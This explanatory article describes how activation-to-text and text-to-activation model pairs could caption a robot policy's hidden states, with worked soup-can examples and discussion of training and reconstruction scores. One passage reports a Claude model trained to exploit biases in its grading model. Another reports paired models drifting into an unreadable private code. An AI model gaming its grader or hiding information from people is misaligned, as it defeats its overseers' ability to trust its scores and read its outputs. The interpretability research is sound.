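# Explaining a robot policy's hidden states with activation-to-text and text-to-activation models

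## Robot policies, hidden states and intents

A robot policy is a neural network that chooses a robot's actions from camera images, an instruction and, often, readings from the robot's joints. To turn these inputs into an action, the network computes many intermediate vectors, called hidden states (or activations, in many papers). Whatever the policy extracts about the scene and the task passes through these vectors, but people can't read them because each one is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more.

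Researchers would like to read a robot policy's hidden states because the robot's behaviour often doesn't show why it failed. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. Someone watching cannot tell whether the policy had the bowl's position wrong or started closing the gripper too early.

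One proposed way to read a robot policy's hidden state uses two further models. An explainer receives the hidden state and a statement of what the robot is meant to do, then writes a short caption about the state. A reconstruction model tries to rebuild the hidden state from the caption. A close match means that the caption carried information about the state, but the caption could still be false. The pairs of models that researchers published in 2026 read the hidden states of language models, and most of what researchers know about the hidden states of robot policies comes from other tools.

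### From images and an instruction to movement

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to produce text about images, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks.

The policy first turns its inputs into tokens. A vision encoder converts each small patch of the camera image into a vector. A tokenizer splits the instruction into words and pieces of words, each of which also gets a vector. Some policies add tokens for the joint angles and the gripper. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using an operation called attention to bring in information from other positions. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the word "can" may therefore hold information about the can's location as well as the word itself.

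VLAs differ in how they turn these vectors into movements. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, produces movements the way a language model produces words. Each action has seven dimensions, with three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper (*Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, 2026). The developers divided the range of each dimension into 256 equal bins and gave every bin a token (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The tokenizer had room for only 100 new tokens, so they overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. If the sideways movements in the training data ranged from 2 cm left to 2 cm right (an invented figure), each bin would cover about 0.16 mm, and the policy would pick one. Training is ordinary next-token prediction. At each step, the policy sees a single image and the instruction, with no history (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*,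 2025).

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, works differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, feed it images from several cameras, the instruction, and the robot's own configuration (joint angles, gripper pose and so on) written out as text tokens. The model first generates a subtask in words. Given "put away the dishes", it might produce "pick up the plate". It then generates movements that depend on the subtask and no longer on the original instruction:

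p(actions, subtask | observation, instruction) = p(subtask | observation, instruction) × p(actions | observation, subtask)

The movements come from an action expert, a smaller transformer with its own weights that the same company introduced in *π0* (2024). It processes 50 action tokens at once, one for each of the next 50 movements, which cover about a second of motion at the robot's control rate. It generates the movements by flow matching. During training, the developers blend a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω* to get τ*a* + (1 − τ)*ω*, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement), and train the expert to predict the difference *ω* − *a*. When the robot is running, the expert starts from pure noise and subtracts a portion of the predicted difference in each of ten denoising steps. The resulting movements are continuous values, not bins. The expert uses vectors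 from the backbone, the large vision-language part of the model, but the backbone receives no information from the expert.

### What one hidden state is

A hidden state is the vector a network computes at one layer, one token position and one time step of a rollout (one complete attempt at a task). An action expert's hidden states have a fourth index, the denoising step, because the expert runs ten times on the same camera image. Robot time, which advances as the robot moves, is easy to confuse with denoising time, which runs from start to finish within a single decision.

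These indices identify many vectors. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers and a width of 1,024, so one chunk of movement involves 18 × 50 × 10 = 9,000 hidden states at the action tokens, or about nine million numbers. The backbone also has 18 layers, with a vector of 2,048 numbers at every image and text token. A caption about "what the policy is representing" describes one of these vectors, and it matters which one. In three VLAs, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traced the scene layout to image tokens in early layers and the requested object to the noun in the instruction.

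A single vector is still hard to read, because developers train a policy to match demonstrated actions, and nothing in that training pushes any one number in the vector to stand for something a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition, which Ahmed and colleagues describe for robot policies. In superposition, a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity spreads over several coordinates.

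A toy case with three quantities in two coordinates shows the difficulty. Suppose "gripper near the can" is the direction (1, 0), "gripper about to close" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "arm moving down" is (−0.5, −0.87). A first coordinate of −0.5 could mean either that the gripper is about to close or that the arm is moving down. When both are present at full strength, they sum to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of being near the can. When all three are present, the sum is zero. Real hidden states have far more coordinates, but they also represent far more quantities.

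### The soup can

In this invented example, a robot arm is working at a table that holds a soup can, a milk carton and a basket. Its policy is a VLA with roughly the same design as π0.5, and its instruction is "put the soup can in the basket". The arm has moved down over the can, and the gripper is around it but still open.

At that time step, a researcher records one hidden state from a middle layer of the backbone, at the last token of the instruction. This is a vector of 2,048 numbers beginning 0.31, −1.20, 0.05. Given this vector and the intent "put the soup can in the basket", an explainer might write: "The open gripper is around the soup can and about to close. The basket is to the right." The reconstruction model then has to reconstruct the vector from those two sentences. Everything in the caption could be true of the scene even if the vector encodes none of it.

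### Four things called intent

An explainer for a robot gets an intent beside the hidden state, and "intent" has at least four meanings that are worth keeping apart.

The plainest is the user's instruction. It stays the same for the whole rollout, and the policy received it as an input.

A subgoal is narrower and changes during the task, for example from "pick up the soup can" to "move it over the basket". π0.5 generates its subgoals as text, so a researcher can record them. If a policy doesn't generate subgoals, someone has to supply them, and they may not match anything the policy computes.

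In some policies the intent is a latent vector, not text. *DIAL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) splits a VLA into two parts. The vision-language part outputs a set of vectors, one per image patch, and training pushes them toward the features that the vision encoder will compute from the camera image at the end of the coming chunk of movements. The paper calls this forecast the latent intent. The second part, a lightweight flow-matching policy, compares the forecast with the features of the present image and generates the movements that lead from the present to the forecast. For the soup can, the latent intent just before the grasp might resemble the encoder's features of a gripper closed around the can. In the final stage of training, errors in the movements also adjust these vectors, so they may no longer be a pure forecast. A latent intent is as unreadable as any other hidden state, so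 giving it to an explainer would add a second vector to put into words.

The remaining meaning is a label that a person or a program assigns afterwards, from what the robot did. Black and colleagues had people annotate recorded robot data with subtasks. *Caption Generation of Robot Behaviors based on Unsupervised Learning of Action Segments* (2020) describes an older system that generates a sentence from a recorded trajectory and its camera frames. Such labels can draw on events that happened after the hidden state being explained. For example, if the can slips and rolls off the table, the label might read "push the can off the table", although nothing in the policy before the grasp need correspond to that. An explainer given this label has information about the future that the hidden state did not contain.

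### Why one hidden state fits several intents

Just before the grasp, a robot needs the same next movement whether it will put the can in the basket or hand it to a person. A hidden state that captures only that movement is consistent with both intents.

Sometimes even the policy's full input leaves the matter open. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLA*, describe a robot holding a piece of bread. Under the same instruction and with nearly the same view, the right continuation may be to put the bread in a skillet or to return it to the plate, depending on what has already happened. For a policy without memory this sets a hard limit. At the image and instruction tokens, OpenVLA's hidden states are a fixed function of the current image and the instruction, so two moments that share both also share those hidden states. No explainer, however good, could tell the two moments apart from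 them. (In π0.5's action expert the random noise enters as well, and two runs from the same image can diverge.)

Lian and colleagues measured how often similar moments have different next intents. They built a benchmark of 12 simulated tasks with ambiguous stretches, computed a vector for each moment with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, and found each vector's five nearest neighbours. On average, 49.7% of the neighbours had a different next intent, and a second vision-language model gave 51.3%. With two equally common intents, vectors with no information about intent would give around 50%. The tasks were designed to be ambiguous, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary work, and the vectors came from general vision-language models rather than trained policies. Recent history seems to resolve part of the ambiguity. A policy that saw only the current frame succeeded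 in 9.0% of attempts on the benchmark, compared with 45.8% for their own policy, which also encodes recent frames.

The choice of token can have the same effect. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, two of the VLAs in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, image tokens come before the instruction and cannot receive information from it. Swapping "soup can" for "milk carton" in the instruction would leave every hidden state at those positions unchanged. An explainer could still describe one of these states as "reaching for the soup can", but it would have to get the soup can from the intent. In π0.5, image and instruction tokens can exchange information, so the same caption might have some basis in the state.

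### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation replacement

A probe is a small, often linear model that researchers train to predict one quantity, such as whether the gripper is holding the can, from a hidden state. If the probe succeeds on new data, the state contains that information, but the policy may not use it. Researchers also have to know in advance which quantity to look for.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a hidden state *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions, *x* ≈ *b* + Σ αᵢ*u*ᵢ, in which nearly all the weights αᵢ are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes nonzero weights, but it uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction *u*ᵢ represents. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs.

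Activation replacement, which most papers call activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run of the policy into another and measures how the actions change. For example, a state from a run with the instruction "pick up the milk carton" can be copied into a run with the instruction "pick up the soup can". If the arm then moves toward the carton, the copied state contained information the policy acts on.

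### Where the paired models come from

None of these tools produces a sentence. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) moves toward this with a language model that accepts hidden states in placeholder positions of its prompt and answers questions about them. Researchers can train such a model only on questions whose answers they already know.

Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* addresses the shortage of labelled examples with an idea familiar from translation. It turns a hidden state into text, turns the text back into a hidden state, and uses the match between the original and reconstructed hidden states as the training signal. Chalnev tested this on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a language model, and reported that the descriptions were often plausible but lost a lot of information and were mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

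Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic independently developed a closely related method and learned of Chalnev's work while preparing their manuscript. They published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* on May 7, 2026, with results on three Claude models up to Opus 4.6. They train the explainer (their "activation verbalizer") and the reconstruction model (their "activation reconstructor") together so that converting a state to text and back recovers the state.

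Applying the method to robots changes the verbalizer's inputs and the model it starts from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give their verbalizer a fixed prompt and a hidden state, but no separate statement of intent, so their results don't show how an intent would affect the captions. Their verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model whose hidden states it reads. π0.5's action expert outputs movements and cannot write, so a verbalizer for its hidden states would have to start from another model.

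## How the explainer and the reconstruction model work and are trained

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an explainer and a reconstruction model for the hidden states of an existing robot policy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the fullest account of how to build such a pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), for a language model. Someone building a robot version would have to assemble it from published parts. Much of the language-model design carries over directly, but the action expert, the training captions and the intent all need something it lacks.

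### From a hidden state to a caption

An NLA's explainer is a language model with the same architecture as the target, the model whose hidden states it describes. Its prompt is always the same instruction to describe a vector in four or five short text snippets, with one special token as a placeholder for the vector.

A language model normally starts by looking up an embedding, a learned vector, for each token in its prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the hidden state to length one, multiply it by a constant α, and replace the special token's embedding with the result. The explainer then writes a caption one token at a time. It samples from its predicted probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token, so one hidden state can produce many captions, and training depends on this variety.

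The explainer is sensitive to α. In the open models, α is well above the length of a typical embedding, and a reasonable default is the 75th percentile of the hidden states' lengths at the chosen layer. The researchers suspect that a long vector passes through the explainer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the depth where the weights can use it, but they haven't studied this carefully. To choose α, they trained explainers at several values, once with the correct captions and once with randomly assigned ones, and kept the value with the largest gap in final loss between the two. The vector doesn't help predict random captions, so a large gap means the explainer is getting information from the vector.

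Chalnev inserted the hidden state in the way that *Activation Oracles* introduced. The placeholder keeps its embedding, and the hidden state *h* is an addition at layer 1 to the explainer's own state *u* at that position:

u′ = u + ‖u‖ · h/‖h‖

The scaling gives the inserted vector the same length as the one already there. This would be convenient for a robot policy, because hidden states from different layers and parts of the network can have very different lengths.

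### From a caption back to a hidden state

The reconstruction model is another language model with the target's architecture, cut off after the layer the hidden state came from. It reads the caption inside a fixed prompt that begins "Summary of the following text". The vector it computes at the prompt's last token, *a*(*c*), then goes through a learned affine map, which multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

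R(c) = W · a(c) + b

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the map is necessary because *a*(*c*) is the state of a network that has just processed a prompt containing a description. The target was in a different state when it processed the original text, and the map has to convert *a*(*c*) into that state.

The reconstruction model is smaller than the explainer because of the cut. *NLA Models*, by kitft on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a pair for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B in which the explainer has 71 billion parameters and the reconstruction model has 47 billion.

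Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name HyperSteer as the closest precedent for their reconstruction model. HyperSteer trains a language model to turn a written prompt into a steering vector, which researchers add to another model's hidden states to change its behaviour. It only turns text into vectors, so it has no equivalent of the explainer.

### What the training minimizes

The two models share one objective, the average squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one:

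L = E‖h − R(c)‖²

The average runs over hidden states *h* recorded while the target processes a corpus of text, and over captions *c* that the explainer samples for each state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the vectors to length one before computing the error, so the pair learns nothing about a state's original length. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for vectors at right angles. Chalnev trained on the cosine directly and reached a cosine of about 0.8, which corresponds to a squared error of 0.4. Most papers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with the error from always guessing the mean state.

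For any given caption, the reconstruction model's squared error is lowest when it outputs the average of all the states that receive that caption. If the explainer wrote "The gripper is near a can" whenever the robot's gripper was near a can, the best reconstruction would be the average of the states from all those moments. If the explainer added that the gripper was open and about to close, the caption would apply to fewer states, and their average would usually be closer to the state being explained. Training therefore favours captions that distinguish one state from others.

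The objective does not require a caption to be true or even readable. A string of nonsense syllables would score as well as an accurate description if the reconstruction model had learned to decode it.

### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when both models began as plain copies of the target. The explainer wrote nonsense because it had never been trained on inputs where a hidden state from deep in the network replaced an embedding. In some early runs, the captions became garbled while FVE kept rising, so the two models were passing information in a form people couldn't read.

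The researchers first train both models with supervision. They cut a passage of text at a random point and record the target model's hidden state at the last remaining token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarizes the text up to that point. The explainer learns to produce the summary from the hidden state, and the reconstruction model learns to produce the hidden state from the summary.

The prompt for these summaries asks Claude to list, in order of importance, the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last feature must describe how the passage ends. For example, one passage about Korean court politics stops mid-word, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude noted in its summary that the name "Joseon" needed completing, that the account was moving on to a cabinet meeting the next day, and that the passage was written in the style of a formal chronicle.

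Claude has no access to the hidden state, so its summaries are guesses about what the target might be representing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. At least one feature of the summaries, their format of short paragraphs with topic headings, survives all later training. The warm start alone typically brings FVE to 0.3–0.4, and the finished pairs for Claude models reach 0.6–0.8.

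Chalnev's warm start used about 50,000 examples. In some, the explainer predicted the tokens around the hidden state. The rest came from LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about what a model has been told in its prompt. Chalnev expected later training to reinforce whatever the explainer was already doing, whether describing the state or guessing the original text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cautions that LatentQA's questions may teach a model to guess, because they often concern details of a complicated prompt that a single hidden state may not contain. The paper instead starts from the target model's written reasoning. Another language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that could plausibly be answered from the hidden states of the first.

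### One round of joint training

After the warm start, the two models train together. In each round, the explainer writes several captions for every hidden state in a batch, and the reconstruction model turns each caption back into a vector. The squared errors between these vectors and the original hidden states are used to update both models.

The reconstruction model's update is ordinary regression. The captions are its inputs, the original hidden states are its targets, and its weights θ take one step along the gradient of the error:

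∇ E‖h − R_θ(c)‖²

Gradients can't pass directly back through the caption to the explainer, because the caption is a sequence of discrete words. A tiny change in the explainer's weights either leaves a sampled word unchanged or replaces it with another. Chalnev tried a differentiable approximation to sampling but had not got it to work. Both projects instead use reinforcement learning, which makes captions with higher rewards more likely. A caption's reward is the negative squared error of the reconstruction.

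For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The "policy" in its name is the explainer here and has nothing to do with a robot. GRPO compares each caption's reward *r*ᵢ with the rewards of the other captions for the same hidden state:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The result, *A*ᵢ, is the caption's advantage. In the example below, the explainer samples four captions for the soup-can state, recorded just before the grasp. The captions and errors are invented.

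| Caption | Squared error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "The open gripper is around the soup can and about to close. The basket is to the right." | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| "The gripper is about to close on a can." | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| "The arm is moving down toward the table." | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| "The robot is carrying a carton." | 0.60 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is −0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.112, so the first caption's advantage is (−0.30 + 0.45)/0.112 ≈ 1.34. The explainer's weights then move in the direction

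Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(cᵢ | h)

This makes the first two captions more likely for states like this one and the last two less likely. The reconstruction model trains on all four captions, with an average error of 0.45. The two updates happen in parallel, but the regression step doesn't change the explainer's weights, and the explainer's reward uses the reconstruction model as a fixed scorer.

Every word in a caption gets the same advantage. If "The basket is to the right" didn't improve the reconstruction, a single update would still make it more likely, because it appeared in the best of the four captions. Such effects should average out over many samples.

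The advantages also don't reflect the absolute size of the differences in error. Errors of 0.435, 0.445, 0.455 and 0.465 would produce the same four advantages as in the table, even though the captions are almost equally good. Part of each update is therefore noise. Larger groups help, and ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports using eight captions per state partly for this reason.

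Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two changes to this basic reward. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the explainer's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. With a weight β on the penalty, the explainer maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(explainer ‖ reference)

In Chalnev's version, the reference is the original language model without any of the new training. The penalty discourages drift into a private code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit it, along with the warm start, for keeping captions readable. Writing quality still declined steadily over their training runs.

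The other change is to compute the reward as −log of the squared error instead of from the error itself. The four advantages then become 1.44, 0.33, −0.53 and −1.24, so the best caption stands out more and the worst counts for a little less. The researchers added the logarithm because a few hidden states in Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, were far longer than the rest and produced enormous errors. They now scale every vector to length one, which removes that problem. In informal tests, training without the logarithm converged more slowly but produced noticeably better-written captions at the same FVE. Someone building a robot version could reasonably start without it, as *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does in its baseline.

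### How much training it takes

That baseline reads layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B and trains for 500 rounds with a batch size of 256 and eight captions per state. The pair that ceselder trained for the larger Qwen3.6-27B went from 53% FVE to about 78% over 800 rounds of reinforcement learning. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 processors to raise FVE from 38% to 71%. They found that FVE rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles.

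Individuals can train smaller versions of these models. *Exploring Generalization in NLA's* describes one person's reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B. It trains the reconstruction model first, then the explainer, and then runs GRPO with four captions per state. Cutting the reconstruction model off at layer 20 saved much of the compute. Compute is probably not the main obstacle to trying this on a robot policy, since π0.5's backbone is smaller than any of these language models.

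### Reading a network that cannot write

The soup-can state comes from π0.5's backbone, so a natural starting point for the explainer is the vision-language model that the developers built the policy from. This model writes fluent English, and its vectors also have 2,048 numbers, so the state fits into the placeholder without conversion. Its lower layers could serve as the reconstruction model. The explainer could also start from a copy of the policy's own backbone. π0.5 still generates subtasks in words, but a policy like OpenVLA may have lost much of its ability to write because its robot training rewards only action tokens.

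Training an NLA on the original vision-language model and applying it to the policy unchanged would take even fewer resources. This can work among language models: *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned descendants of the model they were trained on. Robot training changes the network much more, because it adds new inputs and a new kind of output. A researcher would therefore have to measure how much FVE the NLA loses on the policy before trusting its captions.

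The action expert is harder to explain because its explainer has to be a different model, so an adapter must first convert the expert's 1,024-number vectors into a form that model can take as input. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows how to build such an adapter for language models. A small trainable network converts one hidden state into several "soft tokens", which are vectors in the embedding space of a separate language model called the decoder. The decoder processes them as if they were the start of its prompt.

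Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text that led to the hidden state. In the second, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the decoder (a low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) train together so that the decoder can answer questions such as "What was this person's profession?" For each additional model, the decoder and its LoRA can stay fixed while only a new adapter is trained.

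The results suggest that the explainer can be a different model from the one it explains with little loss in answer quality. When Llama-3.1-8B read its own hidden states, its answers scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. When the smaller Qwen3-4B read Llama's hidden states, the score was 0.274. Using a 4-billion-parameter decoder instead of a 12-billion-parameter one also cut training from about 34 to 14 GPU-hours for one pass through both stages.

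Both networks in these experiments had learned from text, and the first training stage relies on that. An action expert's state arises from camera images, joint positions and random noise. The only text to reproduce is the instruction, so a robot version would need a different first stage, such as one using descriptions of the scene and the coming movement. The paper also found that the decoder's added weights mainly improve how it performs the task, while the facts about a particular input come through the adapter. An explainer with a poor adapter could therefore write fluent, plausible robot captions that contain very little information about the state.

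*Universal Activation Verbalizer* never maps text back to a hidden state, so the reconstruction model has to come from elsewhere. The simplest candidate is a truncated language model followed by an affine map that outputs 1,024 numbers. For a language model of width 2,048, the map's matrix would have only about 2.1 million entries. But an advantage of reconstructing a language model's own hidden states would be lost. In that case, the truncated copy contains the layers that produced the hidden state. A language model has never computed anything like an action expert's state, so it would have to learn the whole correspondence between text and states from examples.

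*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead reuses a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B without changing it. It uses adapters to translate other language models' hidden states into those of Qwen2.5-7B. The average cosine between the original and rebuilt vectors was 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B's own states and 0.820–0.848 for the translated ones. Applying this to a robot policy would require finding a language-model state with roughly the same meaning as each of the policy's hidden states. That may be feasible for "reaching for the soup can", but a precise wrist angle probably has no good counterpart in a language model.

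### Captions from robot episodes

The warm start needs thousands of hidden states, each with a plausible caption. For a robot, a researcher could stop a recorded episode at a random moment, save the policy's hidden state, and have a person or a vision-language model describe the situation. The language-model prompt is a request for the features that matter most for predicting the next words. For the robot, the researcher would instead ask what matters most for choosing the next movements, such as which object the arm is approaching or whether the gripper has made contact.

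The caption writer should see only what the policy had received by that moment, which for OpenVLA is the current image and the instruction. If the writer watched the whole video, some captions would include details like "the can has slipped once already", and the explainer would learn to make claims that the state can't support. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes this danger.

Captions can still mention the movements π0.5 is planning for the next second or so, such as "about to close the gripper", but not later events.

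Captions could use existing labels, such as the subtask annotations behind π0.5. Some developers convert recorded movements into phrases such as "move right 5 cm" to train VLAs, and these phrases could also go into captions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) marks events in rollouts without using the network's features, then checks which features respond to them. Those event markers would give a caption writer the exact time of a contact or release.

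*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) passes an intermediate state from the action expert through the policy's own final output layers to estimate the movement. A program could turn that estimate into words ("down, with the gripper closing") and add them to the caption as a label. Unlike a description of the camera image, this label would reflect something that the policy's output layers can decode from the hidden state.

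Human demonstrations mostly succeed, so an explainer and reconstruction model trained only on them would get few examples of the hidden states that precede a failure. Researchers most want to read those states, so the training set should include the policy's own rollouts, with many missed grasps among them.

### Adding the intent

A robot version of the explainer would also take an intent, *g*, as input and sample captions from p(c | h, g) instead of p(c | h). The rest of the training could stay the same.

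*Activation Oracles* already uses a suitable prompt format, which contains the layer number, placeholders for hidden states, and any text the researcher chooses. For a robot, that text could be the instruction or a subgoal instead of a question.

A latent intent needs its own placeholders. *PINT* (2026) describes a robot policy in which a learned representation called the Predictive Intent guides both the action expert and a model that predicts future video. The clearest evidence of what this representation contains comes from an experiment in which the video model is frozen and receives no text, so the instruction can influence the predicted video only through the Predictive Intent. The predicted videos still show roughly the right task, so the representation contains at least some of the instruction's content. To give the Predictive Intent vectors to an explainer, a researcher would probably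 train a second adapter, because they come from a different part of the network than the hidden state.

The reconstruction model could receive the intent too. That choice decides whether a caption has to repeat the intent in order to score well.

### Which hidden state to read

An NLA is too slow to run on every hidden state. The explainers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained write about 500 tokens per hidden state, and they consider it impractical to explain more than about ten thousand positions in one transcript. Explaining the 9,000 action-expert states behind one second of π0.5's movement would take 4.5 million tokens, so anyone using the method on a robot has to choose which layer, token and denoising step to explain.

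The choice of layer can determine what the captions mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the model that graded it. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced captions that mentioned the grading model, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up produced captions that mentioned individual biases but never the grading model.

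*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* suggests which layers of a robot policy are good candidates to explain. In the three VLAs it studied, the action expert gets the scene information it needs through a narrow band of one to three middle-to-late layers of the backbone. A caption about one of those layers therefore describes information that feeds into the robot's movements. These experiments covered only the start of an episode, well before any grasp, but there is indirect evidence that the same layers matter later. Keeping only this band in a policy called MolmoBot cut computation by 33%, and the robot completed its tasks about as often as before.

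Each layer may not need its own explainer and reconstruction model. *Exploring Generalization in NLA's*, the small reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B, applied one explainer to all 28 layers of the language model. The explainer performed worse on layers farther from the one it was trained on, but it beat a shuffled baseline at every layer except the first two and the last. The paper concludes that a few explainers spread across the network would be enough. Nobody has checked whether this holds for a VLA, and it seems unlikely to hold between a backbone and an action expert, which have separate weights and different widths.

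At the chosen layer, captioning the vector from a single token position is safer than captioning an average over all positions. In experiments on VLAs, averaging destroyed information that the policies needed for their movements, and the robots failed badly even though the reconstruction scores were high. The last instruction token or the noun "can" would suit questions about which object the policy has selected, and an action token would suit questions about the movement.

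Reading hidden states from action tokens also requires choosing a denoising step. *Encoded but Not in Control* compares what a policy computes under different instructions when everything else it receives is the same. At the first step, the action tokens start from the same noise under each instruction. At later steps, their inputs differ too, because the instruction has already shaped the partly denoised movement. The first step therefore gives the cleanest comparison between "soup can" and "milk carton". But the expert has only noise to refine then, and a caption about the finished movement would be better supported near the last step.

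### Training a policy to be readable

A different approach is to train the robot policy so that its internal vectors are easy to put into words. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) does this in a VLA that reasons before it acts. Because written reasoning is slow to generate, it replaces the text with a few continuous vectors and trains a language model, the verbalizer, to turn those vectors back into text. Each situation has a better and a worse piece of reasoning. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the better one from the vectors, and it adjusts the network that generates the vectors to make this easier.

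An NLA leaves the policy it explains frozen, so that policy is still the one that controls the robot. If the captions for the soup-can state are vague, the cause may be the explainer or the state. *Fast-ThinkAct* changes the vectors during training until they decode well. A clear sentence therefore shows that this training succeeded, but it is little evidence of how readable an ordinary policy's vectors are. *Fast-ThinkAct* also has no reconstruction model, so it can't measure how much of a vector the sentence captured, and its verbalizer covers only the reasoning vectors.

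This may be the better option for a new policy, because the developers can train it to produce readable vectors from the start. The approach can't explain why a policy already in use keeps dropping soup cans, because retraining would produce a different policy.

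## What the reconstruction score measures

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the round trip's average squared error with the error from always guessing the mean state *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(c)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than guessing the mean, and a negative value means it is worse.

Suppose a researcher tests a trained pair on a few thousand hidden states from the soup-can task. Guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.80, and the round trip brings it down to 0.24 (both figures are invented):

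FVE = 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70

The four captions in the training example had an average error of 0.45. Against the same baseline, that would be an FVE of 0.44.

The baseline depends on how varied the states are. For vectors of length one, it equals 1 − ‖h̄‖², so a baseline of 0.80 means that two states picked at random have an average cosine of 0.20. If the researcher had recorded only the last second before each grasp, the states would be more alike. The baseline might then be 0.40, and the same round-trip error of 0.24 would give an FVE of only 0.40. Comparing FVE across models, layers or datasets is therefore risky. For the same reason, converting Chalnev's cosine of about 0.8 into an FVE requires the baseline for those states.

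### What a high score proves

The reconstruction model gets information about a particular state only from the caption. If the captions were unrelated to the states, no reconstruction model could do better than guessing the mean on new examples. A clearly positive FVE on states outside the training set therefore shows that the captions carry information about the states, although in a robot version some of that information may come from the intent.

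A lower bound on the amount of information is easiest to derive for a single coordinate with a Gaussian distribution. Before reading the caption, the uncertainty about a coordinate with variance σ² is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πeD), where D is the mean squared error, because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Subtracting one from the other gives

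I(h; c) ≥ ½ log₂(σ²/D) = ½ log₂(1/(1 − FVE))

An FVE of 0.70 corresponds to ½ log₂(1/0.30), or about 0.87 bits, slightly less information than the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A hidden state from π0.5's backbone has 2,048 coordinates. If they were independent Gaussians with equal variance, a caption would need 2,048 × 0.87, or about 1,780 bits, to reach an FVE of 0.70. But real hidden states usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which can greatly reduce the number of bits needed. Suppose the total variance is 0.80, with 0.06 in each of ten directions and the remaining 0.20 spread evenly over the other 2,038. The caption that uses the fewest bits omits the 2,038 low-variance directions, which leaves an error of 0.20, and describes the other ten closely enough to leave an error of 0.004 in each. The total error is again 0.24, but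 the caption needs only 10 × ½ log₂(0.06/0.004), or about 20 bits. FVE alone can't distinguish this case from the one that needs 1,780 bits.

Coordinates that aren't Gaussian can need less information too. Suppose a coordinate is +1 when the gripper is open and −1 when it is closed, and both are equally common. One bit in the caption is enough to recover its value perfectly, whereas a Gaussian coordinate would need infinitely many. An FVE of 0.70 on the gripper coordinate takes only about 0.59 bits, so the 0.87-bit minimum doesn't apply.

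Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that FVE can also miss information that a caption does carry, because the best reconstruction is just the average of the states that fit the caption. For a robot, "the arm is moving sideways" rules out up and down. But if the states for left and right point in opposite directions, their average is zero, and the caption improves the reconstruction no more than an empty one would. (Lek and colleagues propose a training signal based on the whole distribution of states instead.)

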